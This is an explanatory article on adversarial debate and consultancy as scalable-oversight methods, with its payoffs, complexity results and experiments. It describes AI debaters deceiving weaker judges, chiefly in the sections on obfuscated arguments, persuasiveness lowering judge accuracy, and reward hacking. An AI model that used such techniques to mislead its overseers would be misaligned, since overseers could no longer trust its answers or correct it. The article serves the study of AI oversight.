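# Adversarial debate for checking claims: assigned sides and appointed devil's advocates

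## The parts of a debate over a claim

Adversarial debate is a procedure for checking a claim. One party argues that the claim is true, another argues that it is false, and a third, who usually knows less about the matter than either, hears both and decides. Court trials work roughly this way. Since 2018, AI researchers have studied the procedure as a way for people or weaker AI models to check the work of stronger models. Management researchers have spent much longer studying a related procedure, in which a group appoints a devil's advocate to argue against a view that the advocate may share.

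The party that argues for the claim is the *proponent*, the party that argues against it is the *opponent*, and either one is a *debater*. The *judge* gives the *verdict*. Some papers use other names for the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems while a weaker model marked its answers, and their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, calls the debaters a generator and a critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) calls them a proposer and a critic. Many experiments start instead from a question with two candidate answers, A and B, and give each debater one to defend. The claim is then "A is the right answer", and B's defender is the opponent.

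### A debate in three turns

Suppose a company reports that it spent £910,000 last year. The claim is that its accounts add up to that total. The proponent is the company's accountant, the opponent is an outside bookkeeper, and both have the full ledger of several thousand entries. The judge is a board member with half an hour and no accounting training.

The accountant first breaks down the total into £310,000 for wages, £275,000 for materials, £180,000 for premises and £145,000 for everything else. The board member can check that these add up to £910,000, but that doesn't show whether the four figures are right. The bookkeeper answers that a roofer's bill for £40,000 appears in the ledger twice, in March and in April, so the true total is £870,000. The accountant replies that the roofer did two jobs, and produces two invoices with different numbers and a bank statement showing two payments.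 The board member checks the invoices and payments and decides that the claim is true.

Kenton and colleagues used the same three turns (solution, critique, rebuttal) in the longest version of their experiments. The board member didn't have to go through the ledger because the argument narrowed her task to two invoices and two lines of a bank statement. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed a method for AI that depends on this kind of narrowing.

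The exchange tests only the parts of a claim that the opponent challenges, so she may still be wrong. If the accountant left a £15,000 van repair out of the ledger and the bookkeeper missed it, she has approved false accounts after hearing the accountant answer a bad objection well.

### A judge who knows less

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and ratings help only if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argue in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that for this practice to continue, the ratings must stay accurate even as AI systems reach and pass the level of human experts. Researchers call the problem of keeping them accurate *scalable oversight*. Debate is one proposed solution, in which a second system, as capable as the first, looks for faults that the human would miss.

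To study this, experimenters need a judge who knows less than the debaters, and they have arranged this in several ways. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a *hidden-evidence setting*, in which the debaters could read a science-fiction story but the judge could not. The judge saw only the arguments and the passages the debaters chose to quote, which a software tool marked as genuine when they matched the text. Kenton and colleagues (2026) hid nothing from the judge but used a smaller model in that role. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge arguments that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about technical subjects, such as mirror life, that most of them would not know.

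If a judge lacks only a text that the debaters have read, one good quotation can settle the question. But a judge who reasons less well than the debaters can know every fact and still go wrong, which is closer to the situation that worries people who study oversight.

### Changing one part at a time

In the example, nobody asked whether the bookkeeper believed the accounts were wrong or was attacking them only because the board had told her to. Variants of debate differ mostly in whether debaters argue for what they believe or for a side they were assigned.

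With *assigned sides*, someone else tells each debater which answer to defend, and the debater may not change it. If two auditors toss a coin to decide who defends a company's accounts and who attacks them, either may have to argue against her own view. When the debaters are AI models, researchers often run each question twice and swap the sides, because some answers are easier to defend than others. *Forced opposition* is the part of this arrangement that requires the opponent to attack the claim even when she believes it. Instructions or rewards can make her do this. In the 2026 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the critic's reward was one minus the solver's reward, so the critic gained nothing by admitting that a solution was right.

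In *open debate*, the first debater chooses its answer and the second gets the opposite one. If both are copies of one model, the second will usually have to defend an answer that the model itself would have rejected. Kenton and colleagues introduced this variant in a 2024 study. They reused debates with assigned sides, asked the debater model the same question directly, and counted whichever debater held the model's own answer as the chooser. Their comparison can therefore show how judges fare when the model's preferred answer is right and when it is wrong, but not whether choosing an answer changes how a debater argues.

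Elasky and colleagues loosened the rules further, which makes their critic closer to a checker than an advocate. The critic reads the proposed answer and decides whether to agree with it, and both parties can win.

In *consultancy*, a single adviser with no opponent tries to persuade the judge of a randomly assigned side, and in some versions the judge may ask questions. In *open consultancy*, a term from Roger (2024), the adviser chooses the side. The adviser may not believe that side, since an adviser rewarded only for persuading might pick whichever answer is easier to argue for. Roger hoped that this would usually be the true answer. In *direct judgement*, the judge answers alone, which provides a baseline that the other arrangements should beat if the discussion is worthwhile.

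| Variant | Who argues before the judge | Who settles the sides | Can the rules make someone argue against their own belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with assigned sides | Two debaters | The organiser, for both | Yes, either debater |
| Open debate | Two debaters | The first debater chooses; the second gets the other answer | Yes, the second debater |
| Debate with a free critic | Proponent and critic | Each decides | No |
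| Consultancy | One adviser | A lot | Yes, in about half of cases |
| Open consultancy | One adviser | The adviser | No |
| Direct judgement | Nobody | | |

The baseline matters a good deal when someone reports that debate "works". A judge who always agrees with the adviser is right half the time under ordinary consultancy, because the adviser is randomly assigned the right answer half the time. Under open consultancy, where the adviser chooses which answer to defend, this judge is right as often as the adviser. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the model's own choice was correct on 88 percent of the questions that came with a source text, so this judge would have scored 88 percent on them without catching any of the adviser's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues accept that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

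### Who decides

All of these variants have a judge who takes no part in the argument, but many methods called debate have no separate judge. In one common design, several language models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and the majority's answer becomes the final answer. The participants therefore both argue and decide. They are meant to revise their answers in response to the others, but this means a participant that was right can switch to a wrong answer.

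Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, compared this design with one in which a judge decides between debaters. They counted how often each process failed to settle on the right answer when the models initially disagreed and at least one was right. With two copies of Llama 3.3 70B answering common-sense questions, discussion failed in 86 percent of these cases and judged debate in 41 percent. Part of that gap comes from the counting method, because two models can end a discussion still disagreeing, which counts as a failure, whereas a judge has to pick an answer. Accuracy across all the questions differed much less, at 83.7 percent for discussion, 85.3 percent for judged debate and 85.0 percent for a single model working alone.

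An appointed devil's advocate, a role named after an office in the Catholic Church, usually works inside a group discussion that has no judge. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995), groups worked on a case problem and voted in rounds until they agreed on a recommendation. The researchers measured how many alternatives each group considered and how good its recommendation was. Results from this setting may not apply to judged debates, or the reverse, because bad objections have different effects in each. A bad objection that persuades a judge produces a wrong verdict, while in a group it may waste time or lead somebody to think of a better plan.

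Research on groups also compares the appointed advocate with *authentic dissent*, which is disagreement from someone who really holds the minority view. Work on judged debate mostly lacks this comparison. According to *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups*, research so far has found that authentic dissent improves the quality of decisions more than contrived dissent does.

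Who decides the outcome and whether the debaters' positions are fixed are separate matters, though they usually go together. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two experts try to resolve their disagreement together, with no fixed side to defend, but a weaker judge still makes the final decision.

### Winning and being right

Two measures recur in the experiments. *Judge accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer. *Win rate* is the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's side, right or wrong. Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, which is why so many experiments use mathematics problems and reading tests. Researchers can compute win rate without one, and can train a model to raise it, even on the questions people want debate for, whose answers nobody knows.

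A debater's win rate can differ greatly from the judge's accuracy. Suppose 80 companies have correct accounts and 20 have false ones, and a bookkeeper must attack all 100. If she wins all 20 debates over false accounts and 70 of the debates over correct ones, her win rate is 90 percent, but the judge is right only 30 percent of the time. Something similar happened in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues in 2026. With no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers.

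A judge can score high on accuracy without listening to the debate. If 80 of 100 accounts are correct, a judge who approves all 100 scores 80 percent. Elasky and colleagues guard against this by scoring the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averaging the two scores.

When a lot decides the sides, simple algebra shows how the measures relate. Let $p$ be the share of cases that an adviser wins when defending the right answer, and $q$ the share won when defending the wrong one. Each happens half the time, so

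$$\text{win rate} = \frac{p+q}{2}, \qquad \text{judge accuracy} = \frac{p+(1-q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2}.$$

Win rate depends on $p + q$, and accuracy depends on $p - q$. An adviser with $p = 0.80$ and $q = 0.30$ wins 55 percent of the time, and the judge is right 75 percent of the time. If the adviser becomes more persuasive, with $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.85$, the win rate rises to 90 percent and accuracy drops to 55 percent. If the adviser always wins, the judge is right 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing at random.

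Khan and colleagues saw real advisers move in this direction, with judges becoming less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. With debaters, accuracy rose with persuasiveness. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models for both roles. Training raised the consultant's win rate from 36 percent to about half but did not make the judge more accurate. By the formula, this means the consultant improved as much at persuading the judge of wrong answers as of right ones. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 percent with training, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

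By the same algebra, when a model debates an exact copy of itself and the sides are swapped, its win rate is always one half, however accurate the verdicts are. Researchers therefore measure persuasiveness in matches between different models, and the judge's accuracy in matches between copies.

### The weaker side

If the bookkeeper in the example of the 100 companies may object only when she believes the accounts are false, she might object to 16 of the 20 false sets and 8 of the 80 correct ones. Two thirds of the accounts she objects to are then false, so the board member learns a good deal from an objection before hearing any argument. If the board instead orders the bookkeeper to object every time, the board member learns nothing from the objection itself and has to rely on what the bookkeeper can find and how it sounds. The order adds 76 objections to the 24 she would have made freely,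 4 of them to false accounts she would have let through and 72 to correct ones.

Making someone defend the weaker side can help or harm the verdict. In this example, the effect depends on whether the bookkeeper finds the errors in those 4 once she has to look, and on whether the judge can see through the arguments she comes up with for the other 72.

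## What each side is rewarded for and why the true side should win

In the standard form of debate, the judge's verdict determines both debaters' rewards. If the judge backs the proponent with probability $r$, the proponent gets $r$ and the opponent gets $1-r$. A judge who is 70 percent confident in a claim gives the proponent 0.7 and the opponent 0.3, whether the claim is true or false. The two rewards always add up to one, so one debater gains only what the other loses. This is a zero-sum game, because subtracting a half from each reward makes the total zero.

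Neither debater is rewarded for being right, because the organisers are holding the debate to find out who is right. An opponent who thinks the claim is true therefore gets a larger reward by confusing the judge than by conceding. If she has no real objection but confuses the judge enough to lower $r$ from 0.95 to 0.5, her reward rises from 0.05 to 0.5. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift* (2026) raises the same worry about training AI models through debate, because the models are rewarded for persuading the judge, and strong models may find ways to exploit a weak judge.

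### Why a lie should lose

The case for rewarding debaters this way rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI stated this premise in 2018, when they proposed debate as a way to train AI. If they are right, a debater who defends a falsehood will usually meet an opponent who can expose it.

OpenAI researchers illustrated this with a game in which two people look at a photograph and argue over whether it shows a cat or a dog, before a judge who can't see it. The honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar replies that the green is a blade of grass next to a dog. But grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so the liar needs another lie to explain why there is none there. Each player may also reveal one pixel, which the judge knows is genuine.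 The honest player tended to win when the researchers played informally, but they didn't run the game as an experiment.

Under the original proposal, both debaters could choose their answers, including the same one, so a debater who expected lies to lose would pick the truth. A debater assigned the false answer has to defend it. The premise that lies lose predicts only that she will lose, so the organisers have to learn which answer is true from who wins.

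Debate works only if the opponent can find the flaw, so the debaters need to be about equally able. Arnesen and colleagues add that as models get better at arguing, they must also get better at refuting. Irving and his co-authors worried that once training has made both models honest, they may forget how to catch lies, which would let one of them go back to lying.

The judge also has to assess the last small point correctly, even if she would like the other answer to be true. And she has to accept that one exposed flaw is enough to defeat a case. In competitive debating, by contrast, a team loses marks for leaving any argument unanswered. A judge used to scoring that way might still side with a proponent who made one moving point and one that the opponent discredited.

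### Finding one false entry in a thousand

Suppose a ledger has 1,000 entries that total £500,000, and the accountant claims they total £512,000. The board member has time to look up only one entry. The bookkeeper has added up the ledger herself and knows the claim is false.

The accountant must give one subtotal for entries 1 to 500 and another for entries 501 to 1,000. The true subtotals are £240,000 and £260,000. His have to add up to £512,000, or the board member will notice at once, so at least one of them must be false. If he gives £252,000 and £260,000, the bookkeeper names entries 1 to 500 as the wrong half, and the accountant has to divide his £252,000 between entries 1 to 250 and entries 251 to 500. At least one of these subtotals must also be false, for the same reason.

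Each round halves the number of entries in dispute, so ten rounds reduce 1,000 entries to one. By then the accountant has committed himself to a single false entry, perhaps £13,150 for a printer that cost £1,150. The board member looks at the invoice, and $r$ falls to 0.

He would still be caught if he spread the lie across every entry by adding £12 to each. Both halves would be false in every round, so the bookkeeper could name either, and the last entry would still be £12 too high.

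Suppose the accountant truthfully claims £500,000 and the board orders the bookkeeper to attack the claim anyway. She has to name a half, but both subtotals are true, and the same thing happens in every later round. Whichever halves she names, the board member ends up looking at a correct entry, so $r$ is 1. Forced opposition wastes some time here but doesn't harm the verdict.

The method depends on the bookkeeper knowing which half is false. If she had to guess in every round, she would reach a single false entry only about once in 1,000 debates.

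OpenAI's paper uses the same procedure to count the prime numbers below a very large number. Doubling the range adds only one round, so 100 rounds are enough for a range of $2^{100}$ numbers, far more than any computer could check one by one. The judge does some addition and then checks whether one number is prime.

### One path through a tree of arguments

Irving and his co-authors pictured all the possible debates about a question as a tree, in which each branch is something a debater could say next. In their example, Alice and Bob argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The full case for either place is the whole tree, including branches about beaches and weather that they never discuss. But if both debaters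 are good, the path they take is evidence about the rest of the tree, because either of them would have taken a better branch if there had been one. Similarly, a novice can learn which of two Go players is stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need, gives an idea of how far this could go. Replace the human judge with a program $H$ that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. A single adviser can give the program a piece of evidence $x$ to check. The questions that can be settled this way form the class *NP*. Whether a large sudoku has a solution is one of them, because a completed grid is easy to check even if it was hard to find. An opponent who may reply with $y$ changes the test:

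$$\text{one adviser: } \exists x\; H(q,x)=1 \qquad\qquad \text{two debaters: } \exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

The adviser needs some $x$ that passes the check. The proponent needs some $x$ that passes the check whatever the opponent says about it. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every question in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most complexity theorists believe that it is much larger. One problem in PSPACE is determining who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves, which two perfect players can settle by playing the game.

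This result assumes debaters who play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and the 2018 paper offers it only as an analogy. By a 1992 theorem, a judge who can put random questions to a single adviser can also reach PSPACE. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem fails if the computation has to consult a black box, something that gives answers without showing how it reached them. Human judgement is such a black box, and their solution is to have two advisers compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since given single-adviser protocols for computations that consult a black box, so competition may not be the only solution.

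The judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate in which one side writes out every step of a computation and the other points to one alleged mistake. If there are $s$ steps, the judge needs to read at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits. For a million steps this is 23 bits, with 20 for the location of the step and 3 for its result and two inputs.

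### The digit game

The 2018 paper also reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. Given random non-black pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. In the debates, two programs that could see the whole image, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, took turns revealing three pixels each. They could choose pixels that helped their case but couldn't fake any. The honest program won on 88.9 percent of the images. With four pixels instead of six, the figures were 48.2 percent without debate and 85.2 percent with it. The scoring favored the dishonest program, which played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and was credited with the image if it won any of them.

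The liar had to name its digit before the game began. This helped the judge a lot, because the liar couldn't switch to another digit to fit the pixels already revealed. When the liar didn't have to commit and could win by getting the judge to pick any wrong digit, the honest program won only 74.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four.

The game differs greatly from an argument in words, since no debater could make a false statement. The players could also reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest side could not show that a digit was not an 8 by pointing to a black gap where an 8 has a stroke. This may be why the liar did especially well when it argued for an 8 or a 9.

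### Flaws that neither side can find

The bookkeeper could always identify the false half because she could add. But Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that when people debated physics problems in experiments, a dishonest debater could often build a case whose flaw neither side could find. They called such cases *obfuscated arguments*.

Their simplest example comes from cryptography. Take the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that this number has factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. A dishonest proponent can claim that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value $X$ and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these statements is false, but to say which one, and to keep choosing correctly as the range narrows, she would have to find a factor.

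Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false claim $F$. The debater picks a statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "$A$" and "$A$ implies $F$". Exactly one of these is false: the second if $A$ is true, and the first if it isn't. The debater can split each of them again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, all but one of them true, and an opponent who can only guess has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the false one.

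The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Two honest arguments from the physics debates had about 30 parts each when the debaters had written out less than half of them. A dishonest opponent can say that such an argument must contain a mistake she can't locate, and an honest opponent would say the same about an obfuscated argument. An opponent who has to attack every claim will make this complaint whenever she has nothing better, so the judge learns nothing from it alone, as with any forced objection.

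Barnes and Christiano had no solution. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough that a random check would probably find any flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it fail. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still lists a solution as a requirement, along with good human input and some guarantee that training explores enough possible strategies.

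### Writing out every step

One reply is to make the proponent write out the whole argument before the opponent says anything. In the *doubly-efficient debate* that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, one debater sets out every step in a form a person could check, the other names a step she thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. An honest opponent can find any flaw by going through the steps one at a time. Her work grows only polynomially with the length of the task, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

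People don't always agree about a step, so another version of the debate uses probabilities. Suppose a model is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it leaves out one study as badly flawed. It has to estimate how likely a person is to agree with that decision, perhaps 75 percent. If the opponent objects, the organisers ask a group of raters. The model wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 percent, and otherwise the opponent wins.

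The drawback is that the written argument can be too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may quickly see that an answer is right even when an explanation that a person could check at every step would be too long for the model ever to write. To avoid writing it all, debaters would have to return to exploring a few branches of the argument, as in the ledger example, which would make obfuscated arguments possible again.

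### Making the proponent find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the branches but changes who has to locate the mistake. The proponent, called the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true, without choosing one to attack. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim.

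In the last round, where a person judges the subclaim directly, the prover earns

$$a\,(z-p),$$

where $p$ is the estimator's probability, $z$ is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false, and $a$ is $+1$ if the prover said "too low" and $-1$ if she said "too high". The estimator loses whatever she earns. In earlier rounds there is no human judgement yet, so the rules compare the estimator's probability for a claim with what his probabilities for its parts imply.

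Suppose that a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each of them a 90 percent chance of being true and still say that the whole claim is false, because he is sure that one of the ten is wrong. The prover picks a subclaim and says "too low". Nine times out of ten she gains 0.1, and the other time she loses 0.9, so on average she gains

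$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Hiding the flaw from the estimator no longer helps her, because she can't profit from it without knowing where it is.

If the claim is true but the estimator gives it a low probability, an honest prover can trace the estimator's errors through successive subclaims. Eventually, either the estimator's probabilities contradict each other or a person judges a subclaim and shows that the estimator was wrong. Because the stakes rise each round, the prover then wins more than she lost in earlier rounds.

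This works for the honest prover only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of changing whenever each part has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. For example, suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so it is stable with $\rho = 4$. The ledger's total is much less stable. One wrong entry out of 1,000 makes it false, so $\rho$ is 1,000 if each entry counts as a part. An estimator could reject a true total by giving each entry a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and each doubt would be too small for the prover to earn much by exposing it.

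The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false. This errs on the side of safety but only partly solves the original problem. Barnes and Christiano wanted to tell long, fragile, honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol can't. Its guarantee also holds only on average, not for each question. The bound on the estimator's work contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in a round, and this factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Three of the six authors found that a mistake in the definition of stability had invalidated the main theorem of an earlier version, and the version of July 2026 corrects it.

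### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried prover–estimator debate on small Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters), using multiple-choice questions about long texts. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning and the estimator to match the verdicts of stronger models, which stood in for the human judge.

The models learned very little. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent and the prover's reward was mostly negative. The prover also hardly changed from its starting model. In a debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50 percent, although it was given the text. Guan and Hou list four assumptions of the theory that failed: the estimator's probabilities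 were inaccurate, the breakdown into subclaims was unstable, the prover didn't learn to respond to its incentives, and the stand-in judge was noisy.

Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale. All of the models were small, the debates were shallow, and the only run with the largest model stopped after 120 rounds of training. If a prover barely changes during training, we can't tell where the incentives would have led it. Guan and Hou also didn't test obfuscated arguments. Their results do show that a payoff with good properties in theory may give small models too weak a signal to learn from. Simpler debates have proved easier to train on, and Kenton and colleagues found that these debates reduced reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors.

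### Other ways to pay the debaters

The standard payoff gives an opponent a reason to attack true claims. If both sides can win, as Elasky and colleagues allowed with their free critic, an opponent who finds nothing wrong has no need to invent an objection. But if agreeing is rewarded as much as a successful attack, she also has little reason to search for a flaw that the judge would miss. OpenAI's paper considers rewarding both debaters when both are honest, and rejects the idea because the organisers have no independent test of honesty, so the debaters could tell the same lie and both be rewarded.

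The judge could also reward neither side when the debate leaves her confused. An opponent with no case would then gain nothing by confusing the judge, but would lose nothing either, and an honest proponent would go unrewarded whenever the opponent succeeded.

If a draw gives each side half the points, the losing side has a reason to stall. Barnes and Christiano dealt with one kind of stalling, in which a debater keeps steering back to the same question, by deducting a small part of the score for choosing where the debate goes next. Some questions can't be settled, and a debater should be able to say so, but Irving and his co-authors would reward her for this only if she can defend it. For example, if Alice says that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets to refute her. The standard is hard to set, because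 the debates are useless if "nobody can know" usually wins.

A different problem with an all-or-nothing verdict is that it rewards overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a statement with a 98 percent chance of being true. In 98 cases out of 100, a debater who says 99.99 percent will look better than one who says 98 percent. Barnes and Christiano therefore score the stated probabilities. Under a logarithmic rule, the overconfident debater scores about 0.02 higher than the honest one when the statement is true and about 5.3 lower when it is false, so she does worse on average.

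Guan and Hou went further and rewarded the estimator only for accuracy. Their penalty was the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Suppose an opponent thinks a claim is 80 percent likely to be true. Under the standard payoff, she attacks it. Under this penalty, her expected penalty is 0.8 if she calls it certainly false, 0.2 if she calls it certainly true, and 0.16 if she says 80 percent, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

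The opponent is then an assessor rather than an advocate, and she can get full marks without explaining what is wrong with a false claim. The organisers also need a right answer to score her against. Guan and Hou used stronger models to mark questions about a text. Where nobody knows the answer, the organisers would have to score her against the judge's verdict, and she would score highest by predicting what the judge will believe.

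## Who argues which side: lot, choice and forced opposition

An expert who chooses which answer to defend gives the judge some information before giving any reasons, just as the bookkeeper's objections did when she chose to make them. Assigning sides by lot removes this information, and more is lost when the expert is good.

In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, Gemini Pro 1.5 correctly answered 88 percent of questions about a source text, 71 percent of questions about images, and 84 percent of closed questions, which came without a text and covered subjects such as logic, mathematics and science. On the closed questions, a judge who always trusted the model would score 84 percent if the model chose its own side and 50 percent if it drew its side by lot.

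Information theory gives a rough idea of what this is worth. Settling an even choice between two answers takes one bit. An adviser who is right 84 percent of the time supplies, just by naming an answer,

$$1 + 0.84\log_2 0.84 + 0.16\log_2 0.16 \approx 0.37 \text{ bits}.$$

For comparison, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges how confident they were before and after debates between people about stories that only the debaters could read. The judges gained an average of 0.09 bits per round over 2.7 rounds, or about a quarter of a bit per debate. A good expert's choice of side can therefore give a judge more information than a whole debate, although the questions were different, so only the scale of the two figures can be compared.

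### Why experimenters draw lots

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy with a random side, meant as a worst case. A model trained on people's ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback) may learn to sound right without being right if the raters can't tell the difference. Making an adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time produces this kind of dishonesty on purpose, so researchers can see how judges cope with it.

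Assigning a lone adviser's side by lot also makes the results easier to compare with those of a debate. In a debate between a right answer and a wrong one, the judge starts at even odds, and the lot gives the lone adviser's judge the same start. She then can't score well just by deferring to a good adviser, which makes it easier to see what the discussion adds. A researcher who had run such experiments defended them on these grounds in the comments on *Open consultancy*, the 2024 post in which Fabien Roger argued for letting advisers choose. The researcher did not want to use random sides to answer real questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study in which people judged claims about COVID-19, also kept the random side for comparability.

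In debate as OpenAI first proposed it, both debaters choose their answers instead of drawing lots for sides. After training, the organisers can take the model's answer without running a debate.

### Roger's argument for a free choice

An untrustworthy adviser that is free to choose a side might choose the wrong one. In *Open consultancy*, Roger addresses this by training the adviser to be as convincing as possible. In each round, the adviser picks a side and writes a justification. The judge then states how likely that side is to be right, and the adviser receives this probability as its reward. After training, the organisers adopt whichever side the adviser picks.

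Let $c_c$ be the convincingness of the best case for the correct answer, meaning the probability that the judge gives that answer after hearing the case. Let $c_i$ be the convincingness of the best case for the incorrect answer. An adviser that knows both numbers and wants the highest reward picks the correct side exactly when

$$c_c > c_i.$$

Suppose $c_c$ is 0.9 and $c_i$ is 0.7. If the adviser's side is assigned by lot, a judge who accepts anything above 0.5 believes the adviser every time and is right half the time. To do better, she would have to know that 0.7 is a low score for a correct answer. An adviser who can choose a side gets 0.9 for arguing the truth and 0.7 for arguing the falsehood, so it argues the truth. The judge then reaches the right answer, even though the adviser could have persuaded her of either one.

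If the two numbers are swapped, the free adviser is always wrong, while the lot still gives the right answer 50 percent of the time. Roger replies that nobody should consult an adviser on such a question, because a coin toss would do as well as the lot. But organisers can follow this advice only if they can recognise such questions.

Roger also claims that a free adviser can beat a debate, and gives three simplified cases. In the first, the judge is erratic. On some scale of convincingness, the case for the correct answer scores $\epsilon$ on average and the case for the incorrect answer scores $-\epsilon$, but each varies from question to question with a much larger standard deviation $\sigma$. If the two variations are independent, a debate goes to the right side with probability

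$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $\epsilon$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, this is 56 percent. An adviser that can't predict the judge's whims does best by always arguing for the correct answer, since that pays more on average. The organisers then get the right answer every time. Training averages the noise out over many questions, whereas each debate is exposed to it.

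In the second case, the judge reads only Spanish and the adviser doesn't know this. If 5 percent of the texts are in Spanish, the judge in a debate follows the evidence in those and guesses on the rest, so she is right 52.5 percent of the time. An adviser free to choose its side always argues for the truth, in case the judge can read the text.

In the third, the answer depends on a long calculation. An adviser with an assigned side has little reason to do the calculation in front of the judge, since half the time the result will contradict that side. An adviser who is free to choose a side can calculate first and then defend the result.

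Some evidence from people supports the basic premise. In the consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran, advisers with the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. Overall accuracy was 74 percent, which implies that advisers with the right answer persuaded the judge about 88 percent of the time, if each side came up equally often. An adviser who knew only these averages would choose to argue for the right answer, but one who knew the judge and the question well could still identify cases where the judge was easier to persuade of the wrong one.

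Roger gave open consultancy a 70 percent chance of beating debate on QuALITY, the set of story questions used in many of these experiments, and a 50 percent chance on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Both forecasts assume an adviser trained by reinforcement learning.

### Convincing alone, unconvincing against an opponent

Akbir Khan, the first author of the 2024 experiments on persuasive debaters, objected that how convincing an argument is depends on whether an opponent is present. Khan could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who heard only one of them might well accept it, but a judge who heard both would have to choose between them.

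In a debate, the judge's probabilities for the two sides must add up to one. When the judge hears the arguments separately, both can score close to one, and the true one may not score higher. Suppose the false proof scores 0.95 alone and the true proof, which is harder to follow, scores 0.93. An adviser who can choose which side to argue picks the false one. If an opponent can point to the faulty line, the judge might give the false proof only 0.2. Khan's objection also affects the model of the erratic judge, which assumes that putting the two cases side by side doesn't change how convincing either is.

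Roger agreed that debate would probably work better than open consultancy with very capable AIs, largely because of how arguments interact, but he thought it was unclear when this would start to matter and for which tasks.

The other difficulty is that if the adviser is usually right, the judge can learn to defer and give it full marks every time, which leaves the adviser nothing to learn from. Roger anticipated this in *Open consultancy* and proposed that, during training, the judge should score each justification as if the side had been assigned by lot, ignoring that the adviser chose it. The organisers use the information in that choice only afterwards, when they adopt the adviser's answer.

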